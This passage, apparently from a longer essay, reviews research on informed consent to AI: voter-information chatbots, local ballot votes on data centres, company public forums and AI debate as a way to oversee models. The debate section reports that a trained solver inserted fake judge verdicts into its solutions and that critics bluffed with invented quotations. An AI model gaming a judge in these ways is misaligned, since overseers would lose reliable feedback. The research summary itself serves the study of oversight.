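Participants also explained how they intended to vote, and a language model graded their reasoning out of ten. The chatbot group did no better here either. All participants could keep using their guide or chatbot during the week, but only about one in seven did. Chatbot users who went back to it scored nine percentage points higher on the second quiz than those who didn't. Guide users who went back scored no higher on the quiz, but their reasoning scored about 0.8 points higher. These people chose to return, so they may already have been more interested in the election.

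Help that works only while it is at hand can be enough for a single decision, provided people have it when they decide. A patient who understands the risks of an operation when she agrees to it has still consented, even if she forgets them by the following week. Similarly, a voter doesn't need to remember the guide if she has it in front of her when she fills in her ballot. California opened voting on 7 October, almost a month before election day, which meant many people could have voted with the chatbot open. But a patient who hears about an AI scribe just before the recording starts doesn't have such help when she decides.

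Understanding the terms when agreeing to them isn't enough if consent has to last. If a clinic extends how long it keeps recordings, a patient who has forgotten the original limit won't recognise the new one as a change, so she will have no reason to ask the chatbot about it. A deployer that relies on continuing consent could keep the chatbot available and have it tell people when the terms they accepted have changed.

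Another difficulty, even for a single decision, is that the quiz told people what to look up, which a ballot or consent form doesn't do. The in-depth results show that a chatbot can find a fact for someone who knows which fact she needs, but not that it would lead her to the fact most likely to change her mind.

### Whether the votes changed

In the third survey, 913 participants reported whether and how they had voted. The chatbot had no clear effect on turnout or on the direction of the vote. For two of the propositions, though, the experiment was too small to rule out a large effect. Support for Proposition 33 was 8.6 percentage points higher in the chatbot group, with a standard error of 6.8, so the 95% confidence interval is

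$$8.6 \pm 1.96 \times 6.8 \approx -4.7 \text{ to } 21.9$$

The estimate for Proposition 36 is similar. The chatbot may have left these votes alone, or it may have moved them by 20 points.

The chatbot could be useful even if a precise estimate put its average effect on votes at zero. If it corrected equal numbers of mistaken yes and no votes, the totals would stay the same while more people voted for what they wanted. Averages can't reveal, for example, that someone who favours rent control voted against Proposition 33 because she misread it. To detect such mistakes, researchers would have to ask people beforehand what they wanted from the law and then check whether their votes matched.

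### Learning from chatbots and from web searches

BallotBot was a better tool than a few pages of official prose, but most people can also search the web. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk et al., 2025) compares chatbots with web search. Its survey of 2,499 UK adults suggests that about 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election.

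In the first experiment, 1,147 people rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine, and rated all the statements again. Doing this research made people believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones. In the researchers' statistical model, this effect was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

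This fits the BallotBot results better than it first appears to. Ash and colleagues found an advantage when people could consult the chatbot during the quiz, but none when they answered from memory. Luettgau and colleagues measured what people believed after finishing their research, which is closer to answering from memory. Chatbots may therefore have an advantage for looking up answers but not for learning them.

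In a second experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen view or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction left people with less accurate beliefs than the ordinary version did, although other experiments have found that AI conversations designed to persuade can shift opinions. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary by the AI Security Institute, the UK government body behind the research, warns that models are becoming more persuasive and that the findings may not hold for later ones. Chatbots can now usually search the web, and search engines now write AI summaries, so using a chatbot and searching the web are less distinct than they were in the experiment.

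After researching a topic, both groups also agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, to about the same extent with either tool. The experiment can't show whether they were responding reasonably to what they had learned or were swayed by slanted sources. Someone who wants an assistant to correct her facts without changing her values should expect her opinions to change as she learns.

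In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 such conversations, in which 152 people in the United States and India discussed issues such as crime and unemployment with a chatbot. The chatbot worked from a set of news articles and had instructions to act as a tutor, asking questions and guiding people's reasoning without giving them the answers to a test. Participants took the test and rated their confidence before and after talking to the chatbot.

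The more of its replies the chatbot devoted to explanation, the more confident people became. Explanation had no such direct link to gains in knowledge. Furniturewala and colleagues conclude that explanations help people learn only by getting them to think harder, which they measured by counting words that suggest reasoning or reflection. But the indirect effect they report is negative, meaning that more explanation went with smaller gains in knowledge through this path. The researchers didn't vary the amount of explanation, so the chatbot may also have explained more to people who were struggling.

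Longer conversations were associated with larger gains in knowledge among people who already felt able to understand politics, but not among people who didn't. This is a problem for using chatbots to obtain consent from people who find AI systems confusing, because a long explanation could make them more willing to consent without teaching them much.

### What a vote authorises

An applicant who refuses a video interview at least keeps her face and voice out of the employer's software, but some deployments give individuals no way to refuse. Suppose 60% of a city's voters approve street cameras that recognise faces. The city then has authority to install them, within the law and on the terms set out in the ballot question, and the cameras will also record the 40% who voted against them.

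Taking part in the vote doesn't count as consenting to the cameras, even if voters accept that they may lose, because residents who vote no or stay at home get the cameras anyway and so have no way to refuse. People who benefit from majority rule may well owe it to others to accept the results when they lose. This is a better argument for holding the minority to the result, but it gives them a duty to put up with the cameras, which is different from having agreed to them.

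The difference matters if, say, a camera misidentifies a resident as a wanted man. The city can't tell him he accepted the risk. However he voted, it owes him a way to correct the mistake, and perhaps compensation.

A valid vote also requires less understanding from each person than valid consent does. A patient's consent to an operation is doubtful if she badly misunderstood it, but few people would call an election void because many voters were confused about the candidates' policies. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) lists three common justifications for democracy: it makes the use of power legitimate, it respects people's moral equality, and it can produce better decisions than a few people would make. An assistant for voters contributes mainly to the third, and could be very valuable there because a voter's mistakes about facial recognition affect her neighbours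 as well as herself.

### American votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided on 41 local measures about data centres, which house the computers that AI systems run on. They voted to restrict or oppose data centres in 40 of them, according to a count by the election website Ballotpedia, cited in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). The measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Two measures in Illinois only expressed opposition to data centres.

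Ohio held 21 of the votes counted in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Several Ohio measures passed with more than 70% support, including those in Sunbury, Pataskala and Urbana (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), an organiser in northern Florida says that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Opponents also worry about water and air pollution.

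These votes were real collective refusals, because a town that bans data centres can stop one from being built, while the Vienna focus groups' rejection of a system bound no one. But the voters were deciding only about infrastructure. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and software in another state can still score a resident's job interview. The votes also didn't test AI assistance, and the results don't show how well voters understood what they were refusing.

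They don't measure responsiveness either, because nobody asked the same voters about a quieter data centre that used less water. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mahoney, and people are most likely to organise one where opposition is already strong.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, which voted 325 to 105 against a measure setting requirements for large industrial projects. The measure would have required an independent review of technical information, more public information, at least one public hearing and written findings backed by evidence. Several headlines described the result as a vote for data centres, but the question was narrower, and the measure would not have affected the data centre already under construction there. The mayor, Blake Hankey, objected that the requirements would have been a financial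 burden on so small a city and would have applied to other businesses too.

So the 325 voters turned down a procedure that would have given residents more information about the next data centre; they didn't authorise one. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, told Fortune that residents had learned of the existing project only about three weeks before construction began. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the mayors of Harwood and nearby Fargo had signed nondisclosure agreements with the developer, Applied Digital, two months earlier. Applied Digital replied that it holds town halls and one-to-one meetings well beyond what the law requires. Supporters of the measure blame its defeat largely on the campaign against it, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026).

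An assistant could have explained the Harwood measure to voters, including what it would and wouldn't have changed. But it could have told them little about the project, because the nondisclosure agreements kept the details from the public.

A town's voters can also undo a decision, but less easily than one person can. In an earlier vote, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 10,321 to 1,362, and the ban stays in force unless voters reverse it, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

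### Public forums run by companies

Most decisions about AI systems never reach a ballot. Some companies have instead asked groups of ordinary people for their views. The organisers usually choose a roughly representative group by lottery, give participants information and time to discuss it, and ask for their recommendations. Meta has held Community Forums on AI. Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for a chatbot to follow.

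Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework classifies such processes by how much power the organisation gives up:

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the organisation decides alone |
| 1 | Advises the organisation when asked |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision |
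| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a set condition occurs |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place |

They place Meta's forums at level 1, because the participants only inform the company's policies and products. Anthropic's exercise arguably moved the company from level 0 to level 1. Anthropic merged and slightly reworded the public's principles, trained a research model on them and later used one clause to train a model it released. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts, makes binding decisions on individual cases (level 4) but only advises on wider policy (level 1). It was never designed to be representative of the public.

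By the same definitions, the Illinois measures that only expressed opposition to data centres resemble level 1. Some of the other measures in November required voter approval for any project that used more than a set amount of land, electricity or water. Those are close to level 4, since exceeding the limit triggers a binding vote that officials can't skip.

The levels measure only power. Ovadya and colleagues assess separately whether a process is representative, well informed and hard to manipulate, and they warn that a higher level can do harm if it binds an organisation to a badly made decision. An AI assistant could make the participants in a forum better informed, but it would not move the forum up a level, because a company could give every participant an excellent assistant and still ignore their conclusions.

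Ovadya and colleagues think the case for giving the public power over a decision is stronger when it affects outsiders, when those people can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. They don't say which decisions the public should make. They favour experiments inside companies partly because companies can act faster than governments and know more about their own systems.

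Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, is more sceptical of what companies can achieve this way. On this view, power is legitimate when the people subject to it recognise it as rightful, and good results alone don't produce that recognition. Fair procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but they don't justify its making rules for the public at all. Abiri cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who argues that corporate authority does not derive from the consent of the governed, however fair the company's procedures. Abiri therefore wants public law to set binding limits on companies' rules and give affected people ways to challenge them.

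This objection is convincing against any company that presents a level 1 forum as public approval. It is weaker against a binding process, which takes some decisions away from the company. Suppose the firm behind the Chicago interview software agreed to follow the decisions of 200 residents drawn by lottery. An applicant outside that group would have no vote, and the residents' approval wouldn't be her consent. But the residents could require every employer using the software to offer another way to apply, and then she could refuse the software without giving up her chance at the job.

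## AI debates over a text the judge cannot read

The residents drawn by lottery would have to rely on what they were told about the interview software, and a single AI assistant could mislead them without their noticing. A debate adds a second AI model that wins by showing where the first one is wrong. In some of the best-known debate experiments, judges answer questions about short stories they have never read.

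### How a debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI models through a debate game. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, so over many games both should learn whatever convinces judges.

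Whether judges reach the truth depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. If lying is harder, both models should do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat whether lying is harder as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. In their proposal, the models choose their own answers and may agree, but many later experiments assign one debater the wrong answer so that it has to lie.

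Suppose the applicant in Chicago wants to know how often the interview software rejects people who would have done the job well. During a trial period, the employer hired people regardless of their scores, and 1,024 of them did the job well. The defender model's answer is that the software would have rejected 41 of them, or 4%. The critic model's answer is 123, or 12%. The applicant can't go through all 1,024 files to check these figures.

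The critic therefore asks the defender to divide the 41 rejections between the first 512 files and the last 512. The defender answers 20 and 21. If the total is false, at least one of these numbers must be false too, and the critic says it is the 21. The defender then divides the 21 between two sets of 256 files, the critic again picks the half it disputes, and so on. After ten divisions, the number of files still in dispute is

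$$\frac{1024}{2^{10}} = 1$$

The defender says the software passed this person, and the critic says it rejected her. The applicant opens one file and sees who is right. If the defender had been honest from the start, every number would have been correct, and the critic would have ended up disputing a file that confirmed the defender's claim.

Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers. It illustrates their theoretical result that a judge who can check only simple steps could settle extremely complicated questions if both debaters played perfectly. In complexity theory terms, the judge can solve problems in the class NP by checking a single model's answer, and problems in PSPACE, which includes NP and is probably much larger, by judging a debate. They call this an analogy because real models don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes.

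The debate works only if the employer lets the applicant open the file. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't change their colour. It also had to name its false digit in advance, and without that rule the honest program won only 74.4% of the time. A deployer's assistant that can keep revising its claim would likewise be harder to catch in a lie.

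### Stories instead of expertise

Many tests of debate adapt the sandwiching method by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. Several teams have used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Because the stories are invented, general knowledge helps the judge very little.

The early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer and pick short supporting extracts from a story. Online workers acted as judges and could also look at the story for 90 seconds. The extracts made the judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Largely the same team then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn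 Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge completely. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that software certified as coming from the story. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. A leaderboard ranked judges by their average score:

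$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05t$$

Here p is the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer at the end, and t is the number of times the judge extended the debate. After two extensions, a judge who assigned 80% to the correct answer scored −0.42, and one who assigned it 20% scored −2.42. Judges therefore did best by reporting what they believed and stopping once they were unlikely to learn much from another round.

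In the consultancies, the judge talked to one person, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter. When judges were wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of consultancies, and the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of debates. Michael and colleagues therefore expected judges to become more accurate with better debaters and less accurate with better consultants. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges did no better with debate than with consultancy.

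Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters by making them more persuasive (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*). In the main experiments, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that hadn't seen the story chose the one most likely to convince a judge. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words.

| What the judge received | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
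|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Human judges of debates did almost as well without reading the stories as people who could read them, who got about 89% right in earlier research. Model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. The same judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. A deployer that offers one very persuasive chatbot may therefore worsen people's judgement, while two equally persuasive chatbots on opposite sides could improve it.

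These figures also suggest how much a judge's verdict would depend on the facts about a system. If human judges were equally good at recognising true and false claims, they would accept a true claim after a debate 88% of the time and a false one 12% of the time, a ratio of about 7.3. For consultancy, the ratio would be 78/22, or about 3.5. But these ratios measure belief rather than consent, and the judges had nothing at stake in the stories. Khan and colleagues had also trained 30 people and kept the 21 who did best on measures such as agreement with other judges, whereas a job applicant would probably be judging her first debate.

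Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters, so the opponent's arguments seem to have mattered more than the chance to ask questions. But the judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. Excluding verdicts in which the judge was less than 75% confident kept 65% of the debated questions and raised accuracy to 94%. This is encouraging, given that people who felt well informed by a consent form often weren't.

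### Why verified quotations matter

The debaters used a tool that marked a quotation as verified only if it exactly matched the story, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues used model judges to test how much the quotations mattered. Accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote. It was highest when they could only quote, because free argument helped the side defending the wrong answer more than the side defending the right one. Without verified quotations, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

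Debaters can also mislead judges with genuine quotations. One question in the two-turn experiment was about the main concern of an alien ship that had captured some humans. The ship says its masters will be displeased if the humans arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted this passage and concluded that the masters were probably bounty hunters. The other writer quoted it too, and replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This reply is strong, but no quotation can prove that something is missing, so judges would need a tool that searches the whole story.

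The same problem would arise if a critic said that a clinic's privacy policy never limits how long the clinic keeps recordings. Searching the policy could settle that, but not whether the clinic follows it. A quotation tool can confirm that the policy includes a promise to delete recordings after 14 days, but they may still be on a server a year later. In the experiments, the story contained everything that was true about its characters, whereas a deployer's documents are only its own account of the system.

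The deployer may also hold all the evidence. The applicant's critic can't quote an error rate that the employer has never published. If the defender offers reassuring figures, the critic can only object that nobody has checked them. A regulator could help by holding the confidential records and running the quotation tool on them, much as EU authorities and courts can already examine trade secrets in disputes over credit scores.

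Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) argue in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the model answers. For example, someone who doubts that a conference schedule is free of conflicts can pick one of its requirements at random and compare it with fixed records. If the schedule violates one of 50 requirements, each such check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the violation. Questions that only ask for clarification don't count as evidence, and they make up much of what people ask a consent chatbot.

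Suppose a clinic says that it deletes every recording after 14 days, but in fact keeps 5% of them. Someone who checks 60 randomly chosen recordings would miss all the violations with a probability of

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$$

So there is a 95% chance of catching the clinic. This works only if the clinic can't choose the sample or alter the records. A patient couldn't check the sample before an appointment, but an auditor could do it on behalf of all patients and publish the result for a debater to quote. But Zhang and colleagues point out that people make mistakes when checking, so each additional check adds another chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim.

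### When debate stops helping

Debate helps less when the judge and the debaters have the same information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested nine tasks with AI models as judges, most of them weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, on every task. But the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, which made it easy to beat, so comparing debate with a judge who answers alone is more informative. By that comparison, debate helped when only the debaters could read the relevant article. It gave weaker judges little or no advantage in tasks such as mathematics and logic, where no information was hidden from them. On the hidden-text tasks, judges who were allowed to read the article didn't need the debate.

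This may explain why the 2022 experiments found no benefit, since their judges could look at the story. It also suggests that a deployer with a useful document should publish it before arranging a debate about it. But people don't always read what they receive, and a critic who quoted the arbitration clause might have helped the many parents who barely looked at the KidsZone policy.

Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how an ordinary assistant works. In consultancy, judges were just as convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, so their agreement was almost no evidence that the answer was right, like a consent rate with an R of 1. Debate made judges somewhat less likely to accept a right choice but much more likely to reject a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues saw a similar pattern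 when people read arguments for both answers.

Debates without a hidden text may also help people more than they help models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates about little-known scientific and technological developments raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, although how to interpret that gain depends partly on what the judges already believed.

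Debaters also need to know something useful that the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming or logic problems and another criticise the solution. A weaker model, which could see both the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five combinations of models they tried, adding the critic improved the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points. In the other two it made no difference, because the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution.

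The judges in those two combinations also checked less for themselves. In one of them, the judge had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after a consultancy, but in only 31% after a debate, where it summarised what the critic said instead of testing it. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule. Still, the result is worrying for consent, because an applicant who can't read code or statistics has little choice but to take a critic's objections on trust. She can check for herself if the critic points her to line 12 of the notice, but not if the critic tells her that the model's calibration is poor.

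Elasky and colleagues found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and that rebuttals rarely changed a verdict. One good objection might therefore provide most of a debate's benefit, and a busy patient is more likely to read it than three rounds of argument. Longer debates can even make a judge less accurate, as happened with GPT-3.5 after the second round in experiments by Khan and colleagues.

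Some arguments are too long or tangled for anyone to check. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof several thousand pages long, in which the disputed step uses concepts the judge has never heard of. The debaters would have to keep breaking the step down until the judge could follow it, which might take too long. Worse, an honest debater may be sure a conclusion is false without being able to say which step is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

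The counting procedure works because the critic knows which half of the files contains the false number. But suppose the defender's 4% comes from a statistical model with 100 assumptions, and one of them is badly wrong. A critic who can't tell which one can only guess, and a judge who examines one assumption at random has a 1% chance of finding it. A dishonest defender could make the analysis complicated on purpose. Elasky and colleagues cite a theoretical design called prover-estimator debate that is meant to reduce this risk, but they don't test it in their experiments.

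### Training models to win debates

In most of these experiments, researchers told existing models to debate. Irving and colleagues had proposed going further and training models by rewarding them for winning. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, where a model debated against itself about stories the judge could not read. Model judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Debate also worked better than "double consultancy", in which two models argue for opposite answers without replying to each other, so the replies seem to have helped.

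Training adds a danger, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of learning to be right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this with difficult mathematics problems. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family wrote solutions, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each one eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75. When there was a critic, the same model played it, and the critic received the remaining 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

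Without a critic, the solver soon learned to insert comments into its solutions that posed as the judge's verdict. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake verdicts. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training with the correct answers as the reward reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

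$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

or about 45% of the gap. Two percentage points is a modest gain. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, since developers who have no correct answers to compare with can't tell when a model has started to cheat and training should stop.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead to exploitation of the judge unless developers restrict the players in a similar way. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions didn't help. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end.

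The researchers also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had fewer than 50 words for its verdict. With this judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and wrote in bold and capitals. The judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, although the solver also began to use capitals and accusations. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful to a weak judge than the experiments by Elasky and colleagues suggest.

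Other results from 2026 are less favourable to debate. In a similarly designed study by Wells and colleagues, solvers became more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the study's easier problems and artificially restricted solver explain the difference. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that AI judges of mathematics are easy to exploit without special preparation for judging.

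A layperson deciding about an AI system is probably more like the weaker judge, because she has little time and can't work out the answer herself. That judge accepted made-up quotations even though it had access to the real solution. A tool like the one in the story experiments would have flagged them at once. It could also check quotations for the Chicago applicant, but only against documents the employer had released.

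## AI debates on science and health claims before judges with prior beliefs

People often have opinions about AI before they hear any argument, whereas they have none about a short story they haven't read. The applicant in Chicago may assume that software is fairer than a tired recruiter, or that it always discriminates, and that belief may decide which debater convinces her. To find out how much such beliefs matter, researchers have recorded judges' beliefs and then had AI models debate science and health claims in front of them.

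### COVID-19 claims before mainstream and sceptical judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) screened 650 people to find 34 who shared the scientific mainstream's view of COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. These 68 judges then assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Judges who were right about the pandemic in general could still get a specific claim wrong. For example, someone who believes in masks might wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks filter the air less well than surgical ones, because it sounds like an attack on masks.

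In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued for three rounds about whether a claim was true. They cited sources, and the judge could question them. In the consultancies, a single copy argued for an answer that was right about half the time. The judges completed 448 sessions of each kind, at about 11 minutes per session.

| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before consultancy | Correct after consultancy |
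|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy overall. The gap was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the gap among sceptics could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate.

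The published version of the study adds climate change claims for the human judges. Rahman and colleagues report that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

The consultancy results show that one confident adviser can mislead judges who start with the right answer. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of these judges' final answers were right. The figure was 40% for mainstream judges and 61% for sceptics. People who distrust official advice may also be slower to trust an AI adviser, though the study didn't test this.

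The published figures also allow a rough calculation of how far the judges' agreement depended on the truth. They ended up agreeing with about 84% of consultants that were right and 63% of those that were wrong, a ratio of only 1.3. If judges were equally good at recognising true and false claims after a debate, the ratio would be

$$\frac{70.1}{29.9} \approx 2.3$$

This is better, but far below the 7.3 from the debates about stories, where the debaters could quote a text that contained the answer.

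Debate also gave judges a more realistic idea of how much they knew. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% confidence gives a score of 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancies, in which they talked to a single adviser, they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had reported 50% every time. Even after debates, judges who were more than 80% confident were right less often than they thought.

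Firm beliefs were harder to correct. Among judges who began with a wrong answer, debate led those less than 40% confident in it to the right answer 62% of the time, but those more than 70% confident only 33% of the time.

The study is a weaker test of prior beliefs than it looks, because the two groups were almost equally accurate at the start. General scepticism about COVID-19 barely affected how people judged these particular claims. A harder test would use claims that a false general belief leads people to misjudge.

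### Unfamiliar science and a low starting point

For their 2026 experiments with 507 participants, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as exoplanets and mirror-image molecules. For each, they asked which of two general statements was true, for example whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then asked a more specific question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research and decided that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never worked will probably choose the second answer, which is false.

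After answering a question, participants in the main debate condition read an exchange between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy defended one answer in three turns of up to 100 words. The participants then answered the question again. Each participant judged only one debate, and they were told not to look anything up.

| General belief beforehand | People | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
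|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 29 (62%) | 33 (70%) |
| Mistaken | 45 | 9 (20%) | 20 (44%) |
| All | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) |

The starting figure of 41.3% is below the 50% expected from guessing because of the experiment's design. The researchers wanted about half the judges to hold the mistaken general belief, so they removed some responses at random where one side was too large. They also wrote each false answer to fit that belief. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how much the public knows about these subjects. The design left plenty of room for improvement and let the researchers see whether judges also abandoned correct answers after debate.

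After the debates, nineteen people switched from wrong to right, and four from right to wrong. The group with the mistaken belief improved, and the other group improved slightly. If the debates had merely confused people into guessing, the first group would still have improved, from 20% towards 50%, but the other group would have got worse. The overall improvement is statistically significant (p = .028), but the change within each group is not.

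An accuracy of 57.6% is still poor. These judges were wrong more than two times in five, and with 92 people the 95% confidence interval is roughly

$$57.6 \pm 10.1 \approx 47.5 \text{ to } 67.7$$

so their final accuracy can't be told apart from that of a coin toss. Those who began with the mistaken belief remained below 50%. If the Chicago applicant judged claims about the interview software this well, and agreed whenever she believed the reassuring claim, R would be only about 1.4.

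Consultancy, in which people talked to a single Claude consultant, didn't improve accuracy. Of 80 people, 41 were right beforehand (51.3%) and 39 afterwards (48.8%). Thirty-four changed their answers, 18 for the worse and 16 for the better. Average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in debates. A deployer that asked people only how sure they felt would have concluded that the single consultant worked better.

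The difference between the two methods is less certain than it appears. The consultancy group started ten points higher, so it had less to gain, and the nine-point gap at the end could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. One general statement they count as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A reader thinking of a transplantable heart could reasonably deny this, so the study may overstate how mistaken some judges were.

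A simpler option than either method is to ask a good model and believe its answer. When Carro and colleagues asked AI models the same questions without first giving them a false belief, Gemini 3 Flash was right 93% of the time before reading any debate. Neither human study compared debate with direct advice from a good model. Recchia and colleagues write that they know of no public test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model that was free to choose its own answer.

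Debate could still be useful for consent. A model can answer questions about supersonic aircraft because its training data covers them, but that data won't include an employer's unpublished error rates. The applicant might also have good reason to think the chatbot on the employer's website would defend the employer's answer whether or not it was true, and the consultancy experiments reasonably represent that situation.

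### Whether a correction carries over to related questions

An assistant can't stage a debate about every fact that might matter to someone, so it would help if correcting one mistake also corrected others that depend on the same belief. For example, a patient who learns that a company keeps recordings from her AI scribe might then realise that a data breach could expose them.

To test this, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the supposed American ban on supersonic flights might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Before the debate, 50.6% answered the original question correctly, and afterwards 58.4% answered the new one correctly.

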